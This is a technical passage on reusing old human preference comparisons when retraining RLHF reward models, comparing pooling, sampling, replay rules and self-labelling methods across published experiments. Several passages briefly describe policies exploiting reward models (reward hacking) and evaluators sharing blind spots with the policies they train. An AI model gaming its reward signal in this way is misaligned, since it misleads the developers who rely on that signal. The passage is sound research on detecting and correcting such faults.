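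Sampling old comparisons takes less computation than down-weighting them. With six rounds of 10,000 comparisons, giving the old ones a weight of 0.2 still means processing all 60,000 in each pass. Sampling a fifth of the old ones gives the same gradient on average from only 20,000 comparisons. However, the gradient is noisier, and if the developer draws the sample only once, the other 40,000 comparisons have no effect. That can help when their labels are wrong, since Byrd and Lipton found that leaving examples out had a lasting effect on networks, while weighting them did not.

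Mixing ratios can also cause repetition, which can lead to overfitting. If half of 60,000 training draws from the same six rounds are new comparisons, the reward model sees each new comparison three times on average and each old one 0.6 times. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes training reward models for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

### Pooling, sampling and keeping only the latest round

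Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of combining comparisons over four rounds. Their prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for simulated RLHF experiments. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 million (160 million in some runs), and a gold reward model with 7 billion supplied the labels. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. For this test, every policy restarted from the SFT policy and trained against the newest reward model. By the fourth round, the training sets were as follows:

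| Method | New comparisons | Old comparisons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Equal sample from every round | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Pooling everything | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |

The researchers ran eight random seeds for most configurations, but four for the configuration that used only the latest round. They plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence from the SFT policy. The KL penalty was only 0.0001 per nat, which reduced the reward by 0.02 at 200 nats, so the policies could move far from the SFT policy.

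Pooling gave the highest gold reward, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling was slightly better than using only the latest round. All three methods did much better than the first round, in which the gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. The methods already ranked in this order in the second round. Gains flattened after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

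Wolf and colleagues present these results as curves, without a table of scores, so the size of pooling's advantage is hard to state. They describe the advantage as dramatic in their introduction, but write in their results section that the other two methods "do not quite match" pooling.

By the fourth round the pooled set was four times as large as either of the others, so its advantage also does not show that old comparisons are better than new ones. With five passes and batches of 32, the reward model received about 625 updates on the pooled set and 156 on either of the others. The researchers attribute the result to the amount of data, since larger training sets are known to reduce overoptimisation.

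The two methods with equal totals test the effect of age more fairly, and they performed almost equally well. Replacing three-quarters of the new comparisons with old ones did no visible harm, so an old comparison was about as useful as a new one in this experiment. This result may depend on restarting from the SFT policy, which makes the outputs resemble the early ones again.

Sampling was at a small disadvantage in this test. When four rounds use the same 1,000 prompts, drawing a quarter of them independently from each round yields only about 684 different prompts. Wolf and colleagues tried a version in which each prompt appeared exactly once, and it did slightly better between 100 and 250 nats.

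For a developer who already has the old labels, the relevant choice is still between training on the 1,000 new comparisons alone and training on all 4,000. Using the old comparisons requires only extra training, and in this experiment the benefit justified it. The experiment can't show whether the 3,000 old comparisons would have been more useful at a lower weight, because every version weighted all its comparisons equally. A run with 4,000 new comparisons would also have shown how much of the benefit of fresh data can be gained by pooling old and new comparisons.

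Two features of the experiment favoured keeping old data: the gold reward model never changed, so the labels could not drift, and data were scarce. A reward model with a hundredth of the gold model's parameters is probably misspecified, so the old comparisons may have biased it a little. But with only 1,000 comparisons per round, it evidently mattered more that they reduced chance error. With 100,000 per round, chance error would be much smaller and any bias would matter more.

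Wolf and colleagues also tried to keep the information in old comparisons without training on them again. They trained one reward model per round on that round's data, then averaged the models' scores or parameters. With 70 million parameters, neither average was clearly better than the newest reward model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores and using the lowest score from any of the models both performed almost as well as pooling by the fourth round. But both methods require running every reward model during reinforcement learning, so they shift computation from reward-model training to policy training.

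### What developers do

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mixed each new set of comparisons with the existing data and trained new reward models on the result. To make each new set more varied, they collected responses from several snapshots of the policy, including some from earlier rounds. The comparisons in a new batch can therefore already differ in staleness.

They also tested whether newer comparisons help when the total stays the same. One reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons from models without RLHF training. Another was trained on about 15,000 of these, 15,000 from the system that used a reward model to select among candidate answers, and 15,000 from RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed set. The prompts for reinforcement learning came from the same comparisons, so they also differed between the two policies and may explain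 part of the preference.

The even mixture mildly downweights old data. It included about 34% of the comparisons from models without RLHF training and 68% of those from RLHF policies, so each older comparison had half the weight of a newer one. The team did not compare this mixture with the full set of 118,000 comparisons at equal weights.

The final reward model, trained on all the data, was 74% accurate on comparisons from the earliest models, 70% on those from the selection system and 67% on those from RLHF policies. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of choosing between better answers. It could also reflect the amount of training data, since the newest comparisons were the smallest group in the training set, and the three figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

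Another of their experiments suggests that mixing ratios matter less for large reward models. When they raised the weight on the loss for harmlessness comparisons from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. The researchers suggest that large models are better at distinguishing reasonable requests from harmful ones and applying the right standard to each. The same ability should help a large model fit both old and new comparisons when their responses look different, though it would not help with label drift.

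InternLM2's developers kept all the human preference data from earlier models through three rounds of refinement. The data covered responses from the SFT policy and from early and late stages of reinforcement learning. Labelling took so long that the comparisons available at the start of a round might not include any from the current models.

According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta's Llama 2 team started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout. After 14 weeks, the team had collected 1.4 million comparisons of its own, so the open-source data would have made up about half of the total if the team used everything.

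The Llama 3 team kept old comparisons for its reward model but mostly left them out of DPO training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* argues that recent batches, collected with the best models from earlier rounds, better match the policy that DPO is training. The paper reports no experiment to support this choice.

The rule makes sense because an old comparison has different effects in the two stages. Suppose an old pair consists of responses with true rewards of 1 and 2, while the current policy's responses average 4. The label is still correct, and a reward model can learn something from it about quality that also applies to better responses. DPO, however, uses the pair to change the probabilities of those two responses, neither of which the policy should produce. The Llama 3 version of DPO also includes a term, with a coefficient of 0.2, that directly raises the probability of the chosen response.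 On this pair, that term would train the policy to imitate a response worse than its own.

The Llama 3 team also used the reward model to choose the best of 10 to 30 candidate responses for each prompt and to identify high-quality examples in its fine-tuning data. A reward model trained only on comparisons of the latest outputs could have made more mistakes on that more varied material.

A filter may have increased the influence of old comparisons on Llama 3. In both stages, the Llama 3 team used only pairs in which annotators rated the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". In the Llama 2 project, pairs that annotators rated as close became more common as the models improved. If the same happened with Llama 3, the filter removed a larger share of the newer comparisons than of the older ones.

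Importance weighting would have been difficult with this data because annotators edited some of the chosen responses, and the probability of an edited response under its source is unknown.

Nie and colleagues also kept all the comparisons for the reward model when training Meta's social chat models. At every update, they rebuilt one set of supervised fine-tuning examples by having candidate models answer prompts from the latest user traffic and keeping the responses that the reward model scored highly. They used DPO only for small, urgent fixes to safety and style, and included old preference comparisons from Llama 3.1 in its data, which helped maintain performance on general benchmarks. They tuned the proportions carefully but do not state them.

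These projects all keep old comparisons for training reward models, but none published a test of whether dropping or down-weighting them works better. They may keep everything partly because it is convenient, since they don't have to decide which comparisons are out of date.

### Old and current pairs in DPO

Researchers have studied the mix of old and current pairs more closely for DPO. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) gives an open recipe that uses DPO to train the policy on all the pairs collected so far. In each of three rounds, the policy answered 20,000 prompts several times, a fixed reward model ranked the answers, and the best and worst formed a pair. The final policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 31.3%, compared with 22.5% for ordinary DPO on existing data and 10.2% for the SFT policy.

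The runs may have used old pairs less than the recipe implies. To save time, the researchers continued from the previous round's policy instead of restarting from the SFT policy. They say this changed only the order of the data and halved the training time, with no loss of performance. Over three rounds, training on a growing pool takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 rounds' worth of data, while training on each batch once takes 3, half as much. If they saved time this way, old pairs affected later rounds only through the policy already trained on them.

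Responses from other models can be better for DPO than the policy's own. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models for two rounds with every combination of static pairs, which contained responses from UltraFeedback, and current pairs, which contained the policy's own. The same preference model labelled both, so the labelling standard did not change. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

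| Training data | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Static | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Current | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Static, then static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Static, then current | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Current, then static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Current, then current | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3, which had already been through preference training, always gained more from its own responses. Zephyr, which started from an SFT policy, did best with static pairs followed by current ones. Phi-2 did better with static pairs in every case, though sometimes by only 0.2 points.

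Sun and colleagues explain this pattern with two stages of training. A weak policy rarely produces good answers, so it first needs varied examples that show what people prefer. Once it can produce good answers, high-quality responses help more. To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3, which were better but less varied than the UltraFeedback pairs. At the start, the Llama 3 pairs raised the win rate by 5.4 points, and the UltraFeedback pairs raised it by 12.7. After a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama 3 pairs raised it by a further 8.6 points, while a second round on the same UltraFeedback pairs added 3.0.

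They also propose a way to choose between the two sources:

1. Take responses from the static data and the current policy to the same prompts.
2. Have the preference model judge each static response against each current one.
3. Train on whichever source wins more often.

At the start, the policy's own responses won 62% of these contests for Llama 3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. (The paper's formula for this score reverses the two sources, but its algorithm and results fit this reading.) Including further tests on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B, the method picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. This record is less impressive than it looks because the sources sometimes differed by less than a point.

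This result gives little support for replaying a policy's own old outputs. UltraFeedback's responses come from many models, some of them much stronger than the policies in the study. Earlier versions of the same policy usually write worse and less varied responses, so those responses would normally lose to the current version's under this test. The researchers also compared whole datasets and did not test mixtures within a round.

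Data order matters for DPO but not in the same way for reward models. Zephyr reached a win rate of 33.3% with static pairs first and 22.2% with current pairs first. With the SLiC-HF loss, Llama 3's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when current pairs followed static ones. A reward model retrained from the base model on a shuffled mixture does not see the data in stages. But it has to learn the preferences from scratch every round, so it may benefit from varied examples each time, as weak policies do. Razin and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since replacing a quarter of the policy's own pairs with responses from other models barely reduced the reward model's accuracy on the policy's outputs.

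### Choosing old comparisons by loss or disagreement

If a developer can replay only some of the old comparisons, the simplest choice is a random sample. Choosing the comparisons with the highest loss is an obvious alternative because the reward model has not yet learned them:

1. Train a reward model on the new comparisons and perhaps a small random sample of old ones.
2. Calculate its loss on the old comparisons it has not trained on.
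3. Add those with the highest loss to the training set and continue training.

This avoids using computation on easy pairs, but it also selects mislabelled ones. Suppose 10% of 10,000 old comparisons are mislabelled. The reward model confidently and correctly identifies the better response in 8,000 pairs, with a reward gap of 4, and is undecided about the other 2,000.

| Group | Comparisons | Loss on each |
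|---|---|---|
| Confident, label correct | 7,200 | 0.02 |
| Undecided | 2,000 | 0.69 |
| Confident, label wrong | 800 | 4.02 |

The 1,000 comparisons with the highest loss include all 800 from the last group, which have wrong labels, and 200 undecided ones, about 20 of which are also mislabelled. The share of wrong labels therefore rises from 10% in the store to 82% in the replayed set. Label drift has the same effect, because a reward model trained on current judgements has a high loss on old pairs whose labels have reversed, and selecting by loss would replay those outdated labels. A high loss is therefore a better reason to relabel a comparison than to replay it.

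A gentler version reduces the weight of easy comparisons without singling out the hardest. InternLM2's reward models used a loss of this kind, which multiplies each comparison's ordinary loss by

( 1 − 2 · max(0, P − 1/2) )²

P is the reward model's predicted probability that the chosen response wins. The multiplier is 1 when P is 0.5 or less, 0.25 when P is 0.75 and 0.04 when P is 0.9. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report*, it is meant to prevent overfitting to large numbers of easy samples. Many old pairs would be easy in this sense, so the multiplier reduces their weight without using their age. A mislabeled pair still keeps its full weight when the model confidently favors the rejected response, because P is then below 0.5.

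Replaying the old pairs on which several reward models disagree most handles wrong labels better. The developer trains the models with different random seeds and has each one predict which response is preferred in every old pair. In the example, if the models agree about the confident pairs, the rule skips those pairs whether their labels are right or wrong, and selects from the 2,000 undecided pairs, where only 10% of the labels are wrong. However, the rule requires training several models, and they can agree because they share a bias. If all of them favour long answers, the rule skips the old pairs that would correct that bias.

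The models may also disagree most about responses the policy no longer produces. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows this problem in the choice of new comparisons to label. The researchers trained an agent to cross a square to reach a goal. When they selected pieces of its past behaviour to label, either by disagreement or at random, many showed places the agent no longer visited. Labelling only its recent behaviour led to much better performance. They add that earlier researchers had often found elaborate selection methods little better than random choice.

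### Closeness to the current policy and known faults

Choosing old comparisons by their closeness to current outputs addresses the problem that Hu and colleagues found. Without collecting new labels, a developer can have the current policy answer the old prompts again, embed the old and new responses, and replay the pairs whose responses lie nearest to the new ones. Unlike an importance weight, the distance between embeddings can be computed without the probability of a response under the model that wrote it, but for that reason it does not correct for how often the old policy wrote such responses.

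The evidence for this rule is indirect. Hu and colleagues found that performance on simulated walking tasks got worse when they drew 20% or 50% of the behaviour for labelling from the agent's whole history instead of its recent behaviour. But labelling old behaviour left fewer labels for recent behaviour, whereas replaying an old comparison requires no new label. The methods they built on already trained the reward model on stored past labels, so their experiment tested which behaviour to label rather than which old labels to discard.

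Replaying only the pairs that resemble current outputs also has the same drawback as a hard window, because the reward model loses the coverage that makes old comparisons useful when a policy restarts or an old fault returns. Reserving part of the replayed set for a random sample of the other pairs would limit this loss.

Replaying the comparisons that correct known faults preserves the most important coverage of the old data. After each round of reinforcement learning, InternLM2's developers looked for ways the policy had exploited the reward model. For each one, they built pairs that showed the fault, using responses from early and late in the round, and added them to the reward model's training data. They report that 20 to 100 pairs were enough to significantly reduce a particular exploit. Over the project, they collected thousands of new comparisons, including these pairs, while the full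 training set contained up to 2.4 million pairs.

A small number of pairs can matter because the reward model is confidently wrong about them, so each one produces a large gradient. The pairs also share a clear pattern, which helps the model learn a general rule from them.

Nie and colleagues used a similar method when their chat model answered Hindi speakers in English. They collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model's bias toward English and added examples of the failure to the data for fine-tuning and DPO. On a set of difficult prompts, the share of responses in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. This drop reflects all of these changes, so the effect of the extra comparisons alone is unknown.

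Random sampling can undo such a correction. If 20 pairs record a fault and the next reward model trains on a random 10% of the old data, the sample will include two of those pairs on average, and there is a 12% chance that it will include none. Developers who sample should therefore check whether current annotators still agree with the labels on these pairs and, if they do, keep all of the pairs at full weight.

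There is little evidence for choosing among these rules. Hu and colleagues studied labelling rather than replay, and the InternLM2 and Meta teams reported what worked without comparing it with a random sample of the same size. A direct test would train every reward model on the same new comparisons and the same number of old ones, varying only the rule for choosing the old ones. It would then measure accuracy both on fresh pairs from the current policy and on held-out pairs that record known faults, because a rule that improves accuracy on one set could easily reduce it on the other.

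## Adapting to current outputs without new human labels

A developer can keep the old comparisons as they are, without reweighting or sampling them, and add unlabelled responses from the current policy, which require only computation to generate. These responses show what current outputs look like but not which ones people prefer, so the preference signal has to come from another source.

| Approach | What goes in | What training updates | Source of the preference signal |
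|---|---|---|---|
| Matching representations | Old comparisons and unlabelled current responses | The reward model | Human labels on the old comparisons |
| Agreement among samples | Old comparisons and several current responses to each prompt | The reward model, then the policy | The answer that the policy gives most often |
| Updating at every step | Several current responses to each prompt, sometimes with the policy's internal states | All or part of the reward model, alongside the policy | The reward model's own scores |

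### Matching the representations of old and current responses

If current responses had representations like those of old responses, the reward model's last layer could apply what it learned from the old labels. DIAL, which Wu and Choudhury (2025) present in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, trains the reward model to produce such representations. It adds a small network called a critic and repeats three steps:

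1. The critic learns to score old responses as far above current ones as it can. A penalty keeps its scores from changing too sharply, so the gap between the two averages estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.
2. The language model inside the reward model adjusts its representations to shrink this gap.
3. The language model and the scoring layer train on the old comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss.

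Wu and Choudhury justify the method with a bound:

error on current pairs ≤ error on old pairs + (K/2) · W

K limits how fast the reward can change from one response to another, and W is the Wasserstein distance between old and current responses. Training cannot change that distance. DIAL instead shrinks the distance between the responses' representations, but two sets of responses can have matching representations and still need opposite rewards.

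In the length example, the old responses have lengths 0 and 1, and the current ones have lengths 1 and 2. To match the two sets without making every response look the same, the reward model has to represent lengths 0 and 2 identically. Length 1 beats length 0 in the old labels, so the reward model will predict that length 1 beats length 2 by the same margin, which is exactly right. But if people preferred length 2 to length 1, the old labels and the unlabelled responses would be the same, so the reward model would make the same prediction and be wrong.

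Matching can also do harm when the policy improves. If 50% of the old responses and 90% of the current ones are good, perfect matching gives half of the current responses representations typical of bad responses. This is harmless only if the matching preserves the ranking among current responses, which the loss does not guarantee.

Wu and Choudhury mostly tested DIAL on transfer between kinds of text. Reward models trained with labels only on English forum answers averaged 62.1% accuracy on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations. DIAL raised this to 66.1%, about the same as the 65.9% from training on labelled translations. Translation suits the method because both languages contain the same mix of good and bad answers. In a harder test, with labels only on short fragments of arguments, DIAL raised the correlation with human scores of full essays from 0.52 to 0.58, while training on labelled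 essays gave 0.86.

In a test closer to RLHF, they trained a 2-billion-parameter policy on 227 prompts, some harmful and some that only sound harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. After each of 20 passes of PPO, the policy answered every prompt once and DIAL adapted the reward model to the answers. The policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a frozen reward model, though the researchers show these results only as graphs. They did not compare DIAL with a reward model trained on labels for the new answers, even though their automatic judge could have supplied those labels.

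### Labels from agreement among the policy's own samples

On a question with one right answer, the answer a policy gives most often is more likely to be right than its other answers. Lang, Huang and Li (2024) use this idea to create new comparisons in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*:

1. After an ordinary round of RLHF, the policy answers each of 20,000 prompts ten times.
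2. A separate language model groups the answers that have the same meaning.
3. If the largest group contains at least half of the answers, its highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response, and a random answer from another group becomes the rejected one. Otherwise, the method skips the prompt.
4. The reward model retrains on the synthetic comparisons and the 10,000 original ones, and the policy retrains from the SFT policy.

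With 7-billion-parameter models and a language model simulating the annotators, the method's win rate against an older OpenAI model was 50.2%, compared with 46.8% for PPO. With human annotators, the win rates were 57.4% and 55.1%. The test had 805 prompts, so the standard error of a difference between two independent win rates would be about 2.5 points, and the 2.3-point difference with human annotators could be due to chance. The PPO figures also came from an earlier project.

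The synthetic labels were only slightly better than guesses. The table shows how often they agreed with the simulated annotator.

| Source of the label | Agreement | Win rate of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| The policy judges a pair of its own answers | 52% | 46.0% |
| The reward model ranks a pair | 56% | 48.9% |
| Largest group, with no minimum size | 55% | 48.7% |
| Largest group, with at least half of the answers | 59% | 50.2% |

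If a label is right with probability p and its errors are random, it provides about (2p − 1)² as much information on a close pair as a correct label. For p = 0.59 this is 0.032, so even if all 20,000 prompts produced a comparison, the synthetic set would provide about as much information as 650 correct labels. The true figure is probably lower because the errors are not random. The chosen answers averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so training on them could increase any existing bias towards longer answers.

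The rule also leaves out the prompts for which preferences matter most. Lang and colleagues found that open-ended prompts usually failed the agreement test. For example, a request for a short biography failed, while a request for a synonym passed. And if the policy gives the same wrong answer eight times out of ten, the method labels that answer as preferred.

Another version of the method creates no labels and instead trains the reward model's representations to keep what two responses to the same prompt have in common and discard the rest. It reached 49.1%, which preserves about two-thirds of the gain over PPO, so much of the benefit may not depend on the synthetic preferences.

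### Updating the reward model at every training step

A reward model retrained only between rounds still becomes outdated as the policy changes during each round. Updating both at every step avoids this delay, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and the models that evaluate them often converge on shared blind spots when they adapt to each other.

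*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that gives the reward model access to the policy's internal states, the numbers the policy computes while processing a response. A small added component combines these with the reward model's own representation. After each policy update, R2M labels the highest-scoring response to each prompt as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. It then trains only the added component and the scoring layer on these pairs.

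R2M outperformed the same reinforcement learning algorithm with a frozen reward model. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 34.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and from 21.9% to 24.8% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy. On summaries, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. When random noise replaced the internal states, the Llama policy reached only 25.4%, so the states contain useful information.

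The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy's states and 78.6% with Llama's, although it received no new labels. Both policies had already been through instruction training, which may have taught them something about quality that the reward model could use. However, UltraFeedback's responses come from other models, so the test doesn't show that accuracy improved on the current policy's outputs.

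Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, use only the reward model's scores. Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model. This output, called the anchor, predicts the average reward of the policy's responses to a prompt, using the prompt alone. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses. Training raises the scores of those already above the anchor and lowers the scores of those below it. If all the responses fall on the same side, SAVE skips the prompt.

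SAVE raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's average score on six benchmarks from 76.0 to 76.7 with one policy and 77.3 with another. Further training on existing UltraFeedback comparisons raised it to 76.4. With the policy frozen, SAVE still reached 76.4 and 76.5, so a good part of the small gain did not come from following a changing policy.

The finished reward model also worked well for training a fresh policy. For the stronger of the two policies, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 51.7% with the original reward model, 53.3% when the policy and reward model trained together, and 54.2% when a fresh policy trained on the finished reward model. This is encouraging because, in simulated robotics and Atari games, reward models trained alongside one agent have failed to train new agents. But language models made all of these judgements, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge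 that they did not test the policies with people.

### How a reward model can confirm its own errors

A label from the reward model's own scores always agrees with its current ranking. Suppose the reward model scores response A above response B by a margin m, and a share p of people prefer A. The average push on the margin from the Bradley-Terry loss is then:

- with human labels: p − σ(m)
- with the reward model's own labels: 1 − σ(m)

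Human labels stop changing the margin once the predicted probability matches people's choices, but the reward model's own labels always push the margin further in its current direction. In the length example, the linear reward model predicts 62% where the true figure is 27%. Human labels on current pairs would push the margin down (0.27 − 0.62 = −0.35), while self-generated labels would push it up (1 − 0.62 = +0.38).

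Self-generated labels can still help if the reward model is mostly right and its mistakes are scattered. Training on its confident judgements may then correct some of its mistakes on similar responses. This doesn't work for a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer responses, because the bias affects the confident judgements too.

Wang and colleagues give an example of how pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest can create false preferences. Two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", scored 7.469 and 7.719, and this rule would train the reward model to widen that meaningless gap. SAVE put both answers on the same side because both scored above the anchor of 5.375. In their experiments, pairing highest with lowest left the benchmark average at 76.0 or 76.1, no real improvement on the original reward model.

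R2M uses the same rule but also has access to the policy's internal states. When Wang and colleagues tested R2M in their own set-up, it raised the length-adjusted win rate by only 0.3 to 1.1 points, and the smaller policy's unadjusted win rate fell from 24.4% to 21.1%. That policy's unadjusted win rate also fell under SAVE, to 21.6%, when the two models trained together.

The clearest measured failure came from replacing SAVE's learned anchor with each group's average score, which lowered the reward model's benchmark average from 76.0 to about 69. This may be because some responses nearly always score above the group average and others below it, even when all are equally good. Huang and colleagues report a more ambiguous failure. Updating only the scoring layer from the reward model's own labels reduced the win rate on summaries from 75.3% to 66.9%, but further training on real preference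 pairs reduced it almost as much, to 67.3%.

SAVE's main safeguard is a filter that drops responses close to the anchor. At the start of training, a response must score at least 1.1 points above or below the anchor to be kept. With the settings in the main experiments, however, the threshold formula removes the filter halfway through training. In the length example, the current responses score 0.47 and 0.94, about 0.24 from their average, so the filter would exclude them at first but later let them reinforce the error.

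R2M adds a term to the loss that makes scores within a group more distinct. Huang and colleagues argue that this term does not favour one of two equally good responses on average, because random errors cancel out. Their argument depends on the errors being independent, but a reward model that favours longer responses makes the same error at every step.

*ConsistRM* (2026) describes reward models that write out their judgements. It builds each new label from both current judgements and labels stored from earlier iterations. Relying on agreement over time reduces the effect of judgements that fluctuate, but it does not catch a stable bias.

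Training on reasoning problems gives more direct evidence that rewarding agreement can fail. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers to each science question. The reward rose sharply, then performance declined. Rewarding the model's confidence led to a complete collapse, and only models specialised in mathematics were partly robust. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lists several safeguards against such failures but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

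### The cost of a small fresh batch

The self-supervised methods add little computation. On a machine with four GPUs, SAVE increased training time from 26 to 29 hours, or 12 extra GPU-hours, and raised peak memory from 50 to 62 gigabytes. Each DIAL experiment took less than 24 hours on one GPU. Lang and colleagues' method needs more computation because it generates 200,000 answers and then repeats both reward-model and policy training.

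Assuming $2 per GPU-hour and $5 per human label, SAVE's extra computation costs $24, about the price of five labels. But 1,000 fresh labels would cost only $5,000, or 1% of the $500,000 that Lambert gives for a smaller data contract. InternLM2's developers needed just 20 to 100 pairs to reduce a particular exploit. The delay in getting labels may therefore matter more than their price, since annotators cannot label new responses at every training step.

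A small number of labels can also make automatic ones safer. *ABC-Align* (2026) builds on a method that produces automatic labels for examples that already have human labels and uses the difference to estimate the bias:

corrected average = average automatic label + average of (human label − automatic label)

The first average covers all the examples, and the second covers only those with human labels. If automatic labels mark the longer response as better in 62% of current pairs, but human labels on a random sample of those pairs do so in 27%, the correction is −35 percentage points. The correction is noisy when there are few human labels, so *ABC-Align* accepts some bias to reduce variance.

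Developers can also choose which responses to label. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong automatic labels as the main cause of collapse in its experiments on reasoning. It trains a classifier to find the examples on which a correct label would change training most, then spends a limited human-labelling budget on them. This prevented the collapse, while other ways of choosing examples did not. Training on the selected human labels alone also produced large gains.

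None of the papers on DIAL, R2M, SAVE or Lang and colleagues' method compares its method with labelling a small batch of the current policy's outputs. Such a comparison would need few extra labels, because a developer already needs some new labels to check whether the adapted reward model has improved. With 1,000 labelled pairs from the current policy, the developer could train one reward model on the old comparisons plus 500 of the new pairs, adapt another without the new labels, and test both on the remaining 500.
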